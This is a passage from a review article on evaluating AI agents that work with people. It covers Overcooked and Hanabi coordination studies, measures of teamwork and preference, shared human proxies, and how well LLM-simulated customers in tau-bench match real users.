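The agent then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and responds to the type with the largest weight. With η = 1, this way of updating the weights is Bayes' rule. However, a partner may change strategy during a game, and by then the weight of the type that matches the new strategy may be almost zero. The agent therefore takes a small share α of the total weight after each step and divides it equally among all the types.

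Suppose, for example, that there are two types, η is 1, and each of the partner's first 20 actions is ten times as likely under type A as under type B. Without sharing, the odds against B reach 10²⁰ to 1, and the partner would then have to take more than 20 actions that are ten times as likely under B as under A before B had the larger weight. If α is 0.02, B's weight never falls below 0.01, and two such actions are enough.

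In a test with artificial partners, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game. A version of the agent without sharing did not adjust and scored less in the second half. In a study with 119 people, each person played with three agents in one of three kitchens. The type-learning agent scored significantly higher than GAMMA and than an agent trained directly on the pool of partners. The researchers slowed all the agents down because people take only three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten.

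All the agents described so far learned to cook in the kitchens where researchers later tested them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchen as well as the partner. They trained several self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens, saved each at three skill levels, and used the saved versions as partners to train a new agent. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, and to do this well it had to anticipate its partner's move.

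Seventy-three participants played with six agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five had trained in those kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

Variety among the training partners does not fully explain this success. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation. Their pool scored 0.30, about the same as the Fictitious Co-Play pool (0.31) and well below the most varied pool (0.43). Yet their agent did best with people, so the kitchens it trained in, the prediction task or both must have contributed.

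Generating new kitchens requires a game that developers can redesign. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect without changing the game, by penalising partners for entering certain situations. A partner that loses points for crossing a particular square has to find another way to do the job. Blocking an essential step, such as picking up a plate, would make a partner useless, so the method gradually stops blocking situations that partners must enter to do the job.

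Kang and colleagues first tested this in a game where four agents must each reach a different destination. The agents can divide the destinations in 24 ways, and agents that trained separately may settle on different ones. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with the blocked partners scored 982 with their own copies and 957 with agents from other runs. Kang and colleagues also report good results with people in *Overcooked*.

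### Human habits or just more situations?

These successes make it less clear why training with the clone helped. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that practises with it sees a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues conceded that this alone might explain the benefit, in which case it would not matter whether the clone resembled a person.

They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population training should expose an agent to more situations, yet it produced the same failures. A planner can work out a plan from any situation, but theirs still did badly when it assumed a perfect partner. The first reason now looks weak because, as Strouse and colleagues point out, agents that train together on a shared reward tend to become alike, so population training may add little variety. The second reason is still persuasive, because the planner's problem was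 a wrong prediction about its partner.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly. They trained ten agents separately by self-play and measured how each played with its own copy and with the other nine. They then trained another ten the same way, except that practice games could begin partway through. To find the starting situations, they repeatedly paired up the agents during training, let them play, and saved every tenth moment. Each agent still practised only with itself, so it saw the situations that other agents lead to without learning to play with those agents.

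| Kitchen | Ordinary starts: with own copy | Ordinary starts: with other agents | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in *Overcooked* come from agents meeting situations they have never practised. Their results support this best in Forced Coordination, where training from varied starts nearly removed the gap between an agent's score with a copy of itself and its score with another agent. In Coordination Ring, the score with other agents doubled, but 60% of the gap remained. The cooks in this kitchen must agree on a direction, so conflicting habits may well explain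 part of the remaining gap.

The experiment also tested the explanation under favourable conditions, because the starting situations came from games between the same ten agents that later played together. Each agent had therefore practised in situations that its future partners would create, but people create different ones. When Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, they found that placing plates on several counters was enough to stop the agents making progress. Some stood in a corner or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion. The released agents included the clone-trained one, so practice with a model of a person had not prepared it for something an ordinary player might do.

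In some tasks, though, broad practice is not enough. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares and, in some, only one cook can see which soup to make. Self-play agents developed private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, which meant nothing to agents from other training runs. In one of these kitchens, agents trained with varied starts scored 156 with their own copies and −17 with other agents, since wrong deliveries lose points. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 46 with unfamiliar agents there, still far below what self-play agents scored with their own copies. All these scores come from pairs of agents, so they do not show how people would fare.

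The case for human data is therefore weaker than it looked in 2019, at least for kitchens where both cooks can see everything. Agents can learn to play well with people there without recordings of people, and some of the clone's benefit probably came simply from exposing agents to more situations. But the artificial partners may also have helped because some of them behave like people. Strouse and colleagues observed that people spend much of the game standing still, which fully trained agents rarely do. Half-trained partners may accidentally prepare an agent for this.

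A cleaner test would train one agent with a partner that has human habits and another with a partner that doesn't, where both partners lead the agents into equally varied situations. If the two agents then did equally well with people, the practice partner's human likeness would not matter in that task.

Human data could matter more where partners have to communicate. An agent can't work out from the rules of a kitchen that a person who puts a tomato on the counter means "make tomato soup". People bring such conventions from elsewhere, and agents that train only with each other may never develop them.

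Data from people may also be necessary when the agent does not know the goal. In these games, designers give the agent a reward that defines success exactly. Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs such a reward and does not learn what people want in general. If the reward does not match how people approach the task well, adding more artificial partners will not correct the mismatch.

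### Do artificial partners pick the right agent?

Developers who train agents without human data often use artificial partners to decide which agent is best. Five of the studies above evaluated agents with both artificial partners and people, so we can compare the results.

| Study | The favoured agent with artificial partners | The same agent with people |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Well ahead of self-play and population training | Ahead overall, level with the better rival in two kitchens |
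| Strouse and colleagues | Ahead of all rivals | Ahead overall, never clearly behind in any kitchen |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Ahead of GAMMA in both kitchens | Ahead in one, no significant difference in the other |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | Ahead in three kitchens, behind in one | Ahead over three kitchens together |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ahead of all rivals | Ahead of all rivals over two kitchens |

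In all five studies, the agent that did best overall with artificial partners also did best with people. Some finer results also held for both. For example, Strouse and colleagues found that leaving less skilled partners out of training made the agent do worse with both people and the proxy. This is reasonable evidence that tests with artificial partners can reveal large differences between training methods.

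This does not show that artificial partners can rank agents reliably. Each study tested only three to six kinds of agent with people, and the favoured one was the researchers' own. Strouse and colleagues say they used scores with artificial partners to choose which agents to test with people, so an agent that people would have liked might have been left out because it scored badly in simulation. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a method that beats its rivals in simulation but loses with people. A better test would take perhaps 20 agents, including some with poor scores in simulation, have people play with all of them, and check how closely the rankings from simulation and from people agree in each kitchen.

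In the Cramped Room kitchen, tests with artificial partners may have missed a problem because the partners behaved like the agent being tested. Carroll and colleagues found that people did better there with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play one, whereas the self-play agents of Gessler and colleagues scored almost as well with each other (257) as with their own copies (259). The two teams trained their agents differently, so the comparison is rough. But if separately trained agents all learn the same efficient routine, they will work well together, and none of them will stand in the corner as a person might.

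A team's score also doesn't measure how people feel about their partner. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with one trained in a population, but they clearly preferred the clone-trained agent (p = 0.003). A test with the proxy could not have shown this preference, because the proxy only plays the game.

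## What should be measured besides the team's score?

A team's score also doesn't record who did the work or how much effort the person spent working around the agent's habits. The gap between score and preference can be wider in Hanabi, the card game, than in the kitchens.

### A game of hints

In the two-player version, the players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards and sees only their partner's. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared tokens and points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The pair regains a token by discarding a card or playing a 5. Three wrongly played cards end the game. The score is the sum of the highest cards on the piles, so the maximum is 25.

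Hints are scarce, so good players read more into them than their literal content. If a partner points out a single red card, an experienced player may take this as advice to play it. Agents that train together can go much further and turn the game's ten hints into a private code, as in the earlier example of "red" and "yellow".

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed Hanabi as a test for AI, reported that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later agent averaged 24.0 with a copy of itself but 3.0 with unfamiliar agents.

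A training method called Other-Play is designed to prevent such codes by making an agent treat situations alike if they differ only in arbitrary labels, such as the names of the colours. "Red" therefore cannot acquire a meaning that "blue" lacks. Other-Play agents averaged 24.1 with their own copies and 22.5 with unfamiliar agents. Some still used colour hints to mean "discard your fifth card". The method's requirement does not rule out this code, because a hint of any colour can carry the same meaning.

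### Similar scores, different preferences

Siu and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. They expected people to do better with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it. After a practice game, each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. People rated statements about the agent and the team after every game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

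The scores did not differ significantly (t(158) = 0.374, p = 0.709). If the agents were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 71% of the time. But people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood. They had no clear favourite on the eighth, which asked about mental workload.

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. All three scored more in total with Other-Play than with SmartBot, one of them by 70 to 35, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The 19 self-described experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players expect a hint to have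 a familiar meaning, so they may have been more frustrated when the agent ignored it.

The agents may not have been equally good. Scores varied so much among the 29 people that the study could have missed a difference of a point or two per game. One person's totals over three games differed by 57 points between the agents. But even if SmartBot scored higher on average, that could not explain why people who scored far more with Other-Play still preferred SmartBot.

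Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, with 241 people and eight agents, for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers combined six answers about each agent into a teamwork rating. The correlation between this rating and the team's score was 0.35, or 0.20 when the agent that moved at random was excluded. At 0.20, the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

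This time, people rated Other-Play and SmartBot about equally. The novices in 2021 had too, so the change might be because this group of players was less experienced. Agents trained by *off-belief learning* were among the highest rated, so people evidently don't object to learned agents as such. In its simplest form, off-belief learning produces an agent that acts only on what the cards and hints literally reveal, without assuming any convention.

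Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable. Such blunders were rare in games between agents, at about 1% of moves or less, but people noticed them. An agent might therefore gain more goodwill by avoiding obvious mistakes than by scoring another point. It could also lose goodwill by making a good move that looks like a mistake.

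Siu and colleagues hoped to predict ratings from games between agents, and some measures from those games correlated with ratings more strongly than the human team's score did. This ranking of measures is uncertain because each measure has only one value per agent, so the comparison rests on eight agents however many people take part. They also estimate that discarding playable cards one percentage point more often would lower the teamwork rating by 26%. But apart from the random player, the agents differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they did this, so the estimate extends beyond the data.

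### Who enables whom?

Ratings show how people felt about a partner. To find out what the partner contributed, researchers can examine the record of the game. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) do this in *Who is Helping Whom?* by describing each action in terms of the conditions it needs and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are *interdependent* if

effects of the earlier action ⊆ conditions of the later action

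For example, a person puts an onion on a counter, and the agent picks it up and puts it in a pot. The agent's action requires an onion on the counter, and the person's action put it there. The handover is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players don't simply pass it back and forth. If one cook does everything while the other stands still, the count of such handovers is zero, whatever the team's score.

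The researchers tested four agents in two *Overcooked* kitchens, Forced Coordination, where the cooks must hand things over to each other, and Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone. All four agents (Fictitious Co-Play, COLE, MEP and HSP) had trained with varied artificial partners. After a pilot, 31 students in the main study each played a practice round and then 16 rounds with different trained agents, answering six questions after every round.

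| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive handovers | Person's offers not taken up | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive handovers | Person's offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Reward correlated strongly with constructive handovers in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) because nobody there can deliver a soup without a handover. In Counter Circuit the correlation was only 0.19, so a good score in that kitchen is weak evidence that an agent cooperates.

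In Counter Circuit, the agents left most of the objects people offered them on the counter, but the ratings did not reveal this. On average, people rated the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral 3 (p = 0.0027).

The figures for offers count any object that a person put down and the agent could have used, so they may include onions that someone put down just to free their hands. A test with a scripted cook avoids this problem, because the cook always passed onions over the counter for its partner to use. The HSP and Fictitious Co-Play agents took none of its onions, and their teams earned nothing. COLE and MEP ignored 89% and 76% of its offers. Fictitious Co-Play had done well with people in earlier studies, so good results with people do not guarantee that an agent can join a plan its partner has started.

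The measure also misses cooperation in which no object changes hands, such as stepping aside or using the other pot. And a low count is not always a fault, because working separately can be the better plan. Biswas and colleagues nevertheless tried adding constructive handovers to the training reward:

reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive handovers

In training, handovers increased and the task reward stayed about the same. The experiment was preliminary and did not involve people. An agent that earns points for handovers might also pass along an onion it could have carried faster itself.

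### What the common instruments can show

Studies of people and agents use several other measures, each with its own blind spot.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on mental and physical demands, time pressure, effort, frustration and one's own performance | Whether a good score costs the person too much effort | Why the workload is low |
| Rated fluency, or how well coordinated the joint work feels | Whether the work goes smoothly for the person | Which partner does the adapting |
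| Rated trust | Whether the person expects the agent to help | Whether the agent deserves it |
| Forced choice between two partners | Which one the person would rather work with | The reason, and whether either is good enough |
| Collisions per delivery | How often the players get in each other's way for each soup | Who caused the collisions |
| Time spent blocked | How long each player waits for the other to move | Work that a player avoids in order not to be blocked |

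Low workload, for instance, can mean that a person has given up on working with the agent. Some participants in Siu and colleagues' 2021 Hanabi study found Other-Play undemanding for this reason. The researchers gave participants the NASA-TLX, but the only workload results they published were the answers to a single comparison question. The questionnaire's separate frustration scale could help to distinguish people who find an agent easy to work with from those who have given up on it.

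Researchers need to compare people's trust in an agent with the agent's reliability, because more trust is not always better. An agent that is right 60% of the time should earn less trust than one that is right 95% of the time. Researchers can also ask about *legibility*, whether a person can tell what the agent intends, and *predictability*, whether it does what the person expects. A predictable agent is not necessarily trustworthy, since it may predictably make the same mistake, such as always throwing away a useful hint.

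Counts from the game record aren't affected by differences in how people use rating scales, but they can make poor teamwork look good. If one team collides 12 times while delivering six soups, or twice per soup, and another delivers three soups without a collision because the agent never leaves its corner, the second team does better on collisions per delivery. Time spent blocked can mislead in the same way if the person has learned to keep out of the agent's path. Researchers should report both measures alongside the score, and should separately count how often each player gives way.

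People tend to rate an agent lower than its performance warrants when its mistakes are easy to see, as in Hanabi. They can rate it too highly when they quietly make up for its failings or have never had a better partner. Asking several questions about the same quality makes ratings depend less on how any one question is worded, but researchers must still check that the answers measure what they intend. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) tested two new rating scales on data from 409 people, 94 of whom had played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Data from two games cannot show how people would feel about a partner after months together, even if the scales are well tested.

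### Replacing the players with shared proxies

Research groups have often tested their Hanabi agents with human proxies that other groups could not use. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore created the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, in which every agent plays 1,000 games with the same proxies. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, and developers must register before their single evaluation run, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

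The organisers trained the proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They began with behaviour cloning, but the clones were brittle. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies, since under the challenge's rules three mistakes wipe out the whole score. A second stage of training let them improve by self-play while staying close to the clones:

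loss = (1 − λ) × game loss + λ × KL(clone, proxy)

The KL term measures how much the proxy's move probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ sets how strongly training penalises the difference. After training with this penalty, the two-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games.

Dizdarević and colleagues then checked whether the proxies still played like people. The proxies scored much higher with the clones than the clones did with their own copies, so proxies and clones could still use each other's conventions. In human games kept out of training, the two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves, slightly fewer than the clones (66% and 71%). The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, on 45% and 48% of the turns when a hint was possible, compared with 47% in the recorded human games.

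These checks show that the proxies resemble the recordings, but not how people would respond to an unfamiliar agent. The second stage of training also made good play with the clones likely in any case. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation requires games between the proxies and people, which they leave to future work.

The recordings also come from an unusual group of players who all follow the same conventions. The two-player games released to developers average 23.4 points and include none below 13. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) cites an average of 17 for pairs of people on the same website. If the released games are typical of the training data, the proxies represent skilled players in games that went well. *The Hanabi Challenge* also observed that online players often abandon games once a perfect score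 is out of reach, which can bias recordings.

The case for shared proxies is that they save time and make results comparable. In the 2021 study, a session with six scored games took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so 1,000 games with people would take about 167 sessions, or 250 to 420 hours. If two groups test their agents with the same proxies, differences between proxies can't explain why one agent outscored the other.

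The first results are also broadly plausible. In the two-player game, an off-belief agent averaged 21.0 with the proxies, a Fictitious Co-Play agent 14.0 and an Other-Play agent 13.9. People in the 2025 study also rated off-belief agents above Other-Play. But one matching comparison is little evidence that scores with the proxies rank agents as people would. Sharing the proxies can also lead the whole field to make the same mistake. If a habit works well with the proxies but annoys people, every developer can raise their score by training agents with that habit.

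The proxies are most useful for finding agents that fail badly with conventional human play. A small lead on the leaderboard should count for less until people have played with those agents. The leaderboard includes game scores and how well agents predict human moves, but not whether people would want to play with them.

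## Can a language model stand in for the user?

The Hanabi proxies learned from recordings of people playing the game. For conversational tasks, developers usually skip that step and simulate the user, such as a customer or, in tests of medical advice, a patient. Two studies published in 2026 checked this practice by having people play the customers in τ-bench, the customer-service tasks introduced earlier. Both found that an agent's success with simulated customers can differ a good deal from its success with people.

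### How a τ-bench task works

The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, the agent has a database, a rulebook and a set of tools. Seven of the 15 retail tools change the database, for example by returning items from a delivered order. The tools enforce some of the rules, such as by returning an error for an unknown payment method, but the agent has to apply the others. For example, it can exchange items from an order only once, so it should ask about every item before it uses the tool. In one conversation that Yao and colleagues describe, the agent exchanged a single item straight away and then could not exchange the next. The simulated customer had approved the exchange because its brief didn't mention the rule, and a real customer might not have known it either.

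The simulated customer has access only to its brief and the conversation, and it sends a stop signal when it has finished. The reward then depends on the final database and the agent's messages. To earn it in Mei Davis's task, the agent must return the water bottle, change nothing else and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

Because the language model words its messages differently each time, developers can repeat a task to see how consistent the agent is. Yao and colleagues use the name pass^k for the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

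pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. In 2024, the best agent succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. These repetitions all use the same simulated customer, however. If its versions resemble one another more than real customers do, pass^k will overstate how consistent the agent is in real use.

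### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific. Three different people attempted each of the 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulators' messages also differed from people's, as the figures for GPT-4o show.

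| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also pushed back more, with replies such as "are you sure?" or complaints that the agent had already asked. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago. When the agent opened the wrong reservation, the person playing the customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised when the agent told it that a reservation was for a different trip, but still asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

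Zhou and colleagues argue that such behaviour makes the test too easy because the agent rarely has to deal with missing information or an impatient customer. This is a plausible explanation for the higher success rates, but the study didn't vary one behaviour at a time, so it can't show which behaviours helped the agent.

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, the researchers created the *User-Sim Index* (USI), the average of six scores out of 100:

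USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 to D4 compare how simulated customers and people behave, Eval compares the ratings they give the agent, and ECE, the calibration error, compares the agent's success rates with each group. Each of D1 to D4 is an average of scores for individual behaviours. To score a behaviour, the researchers double the smaller of the two frequencies, divide by their sum and multiply by 100. GPT-4o scores 100 × (2 × 1.0) / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7, for short messages and 48 for politeness.

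DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest USI, at 76.0. Comparing one group of participants with another gave 92.7, a realistic ceiling because people also differ from one another.

| Part of the index | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| D1: communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| D2: how much information they give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| D3: questions, doubt and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
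| D4: frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Eval: ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE): agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for over 40% of the difference between the totals, and the agent's success for only about 4%. A high USI doesn't guarantee good predictions of success. GPT-5.1 had a USI of 73.5 and a calibration error of 0.172, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower USI, 61.9, but a calibration error of 0.086, almost as low as the 0.081 between groups of people. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed should therefore look at the calibration error, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately. The behaviour scores are approximate, because they come from word lists and text patterns. D4, for instance, counts signs of frustration anywhere in a conversation,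 even if the agent made no mistake.

The success rates depend on the automatic check of the database, and participants often disagreed with it. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a reward of 1. If both figures use the same definition of success, participants reported success about as often after a reward of 0 (71%) as after a reward of 1 (67%).

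Some disagreement is reasonable. If the rules forbid what a customer wants, a correct refusal earns full reward but leaves the customer without a solution. Participants may also have missed mistakes, such as an exchange for the wrong item, and some of the benchmark's tasks and rewards contain errors. The disagreement still shows that a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean more satisfied customers, though it doesn't show that the participants were right.

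Simulated users can grade an agent very differently from real people. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with three options.

### What happens when only the simulator changes?

Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much an agent's score depends on which model simulates the user. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 retail tasks with each of four language models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

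This difference is large compared with the differences between some agents. In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by only 3.5 points on the retail tasks. If two developers test their agents with different simulators, the weaker agent could easily score higher.

The researchers then compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the retail tasks. They sorted the tasks into six groups by difficulty and calculated

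calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |human successᵢ − simulated successᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of the human conversations that belong to group i. Two of the groups show how this works. In the hardest group, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with simulated customers and 30.8% with Americans. In a moderately difficult group, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with Americans. If a test contained only these two groups, in equal numbers, the average success rates would be 30% and 34.9%, which look reassuringly close. The calibration error would be

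0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0 = 25.9 percentage points

The errors cancel in the average but still add to the calibration error, which was 15.1 points for Americans across all six groups. This measure can still miss errors that cancel within a group, for example if the simulator is too optimistic about one task and too pessimistic about another of similar difficulty.

### Are simulators too pessimistic about the hardest tasks?

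Seshadri and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated customers underestimate agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. The underestimate follows partly from how they defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks by the number of successes. The hardest group contains the tasks that failed all five times, so its simulated success rate is 0% by definition, and any difference from the success rate with real people has to appear as an underestimate. Similarly, any difference in the easiest group, where all five runs succeeded, has to appear as an overestimate.

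Chance would produce such differences even if the simulator were perfect. Suppose that each of 30 tasks has a 30% chance of success, whether the customer is real or simulated. The chance that a task fails all five simulated attempts is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so about five of the 30 will be in the hardest group. People will succeed in 30% of their attempts at those five, and the simulator will seem 30 percentage points too pessimistic.

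A rough calculation shows how much of the real gap could have arisen this way. Assume that, before the five runs, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. A task that succeeded k times then has an expected success rate of

(k + 1) / (5 + 2)

For a task that never succeeded, this is 14%, so chance could explain nearly half of the 30.8-point gap. For a task that succeeded three times, it is 57%, still far above the 39.0% with people. The evidence that simulators overestimate success on moderately difficult tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underestimate it on hard ones. But both findings rest on only three tasks per group.

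Another result suggests that the groups were unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use fewer polite phrases and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different group. They attribute the moves to the new instruction, but a task with a true success rate of 50% would change groups about 75% of the time if they repeated the runs without changing anything.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using one set of runs to sort the tasks and a fresh set to measure simulated success. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators. This leaves much less to chance, but it still defines difficulty from simulated users alone.

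### Which people does the simulator resemble?

An average over all participants can hide differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White Americans who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black Americans who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group included only 22 people of that age. Differences between young adults in the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

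The cause is unclear. The two American groups' messages were almost the same length on average and about equally polite. With speakers of African American English, the agent more often took the right action but got details wrong, such as the item (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2%). It may have misunderstood their wording, but the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

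Whatever the cause, a single simulated customer can't reveal the gap. The researchers chose three tasks at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the 18 tasks had an average simulated success rate of 50%. That average happens to match the success rate for speakers of Standard American English, but it is more than ten points too high for speakers of African American English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

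Telling the simulator where the customer comes from didn't reliably reduce its calibration error. The researchers gave it typical names and a home city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians.

### Why 63.6% and 45.2% can't be compared

GPT-5.2 succeeded with people in 63.6% of tasks in the study by Zhou and colleagues, while GPT-4o succeeded in only 45.2% with the American participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. Because the studies tested different models, the gap doesn't show that one group of people was harder to serve. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o, a much older model, because it came out before the benchmark and could not have been trained on it.

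The studies also used different tasks. Zhou's team used the whole benchmark, including the airline tasks, while Seshadri's team took equal numbers of retail tasks from each level of difficulty, which gave hard tasks more weight than they have in the benchmark. On the benchmark's full set of retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 67.8% with a simulated customer. The participants came from different populations, and Zhou's team kept only the conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role well, which probably removed some failures caused by careless participants. Because of these differences, only the gap between people and simulators within each study is informative.

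Even that gap has more than one explanation, because the participants were acting from briefs. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Some briefs were complicated. In one, the customer wanted to split a payment between two cards and, if that was impossible, had three alternatives to try in order. A participant who forgets one of them fails the task, even if the agent does everything they ask.

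Real customers know what they want and don't have to remember a script, so the studies may exaggerate how much worse an agent would do in real service. But real customers may also be vaguer, angrier or less patient than paid participants, which would make the agent do worse. Only a field study could show which effect is larger.

### Predicting a ranking rather than a success rate

The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from a different kind of task. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine language models on a maths problem or a piece of writing, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

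The researchers then had GPT-4o play the users. With only basic instructions, it wrote long, polite messages, averaging about 90 words in maths tutoring, compared with 16 for real people. To make this more realistic, they had GPT-4o extract a profile of the user from each real conversation and added it to the instructions. A profile could describe what the user understood, how long their messages were, and whether they asked for clarification or challenged the assistant. With these profiles, the average message length in tutoring fell to 24 words.

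GPT-4o also rated the simulated conversations, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. They averaged the ratings for each combination of assistant and problem difficulty in tutoring, and of assistant and document type in writing, which gave 27 averages for each task. Profiles raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

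A correlation of 0.77 is close to the best this method could achieve, because even when GPT-4o rated the real tutoring conversations, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.83 with people's. People's experiences also varied considerably, even with the same maths problem and assistant. In 12 of 34 such pairs of people, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

These results don't contradict the τ-bench studies, because a rank correlation isn't affected by errors that are the same for every agent. Suppose three agents succeed with 50%, 60% and 70% of real customers, and with 65%, 75% and 85% of simulated ones. The rank correlation is perfect, although every simulated success rate is 15 points too high. Such a simulator would be good enough for choosing between agents, but not for deciding whether an agent is ready for customers. The τ-bench studies don't show whether simulated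 customers rank agents correctly, since each tested only one agent with people.

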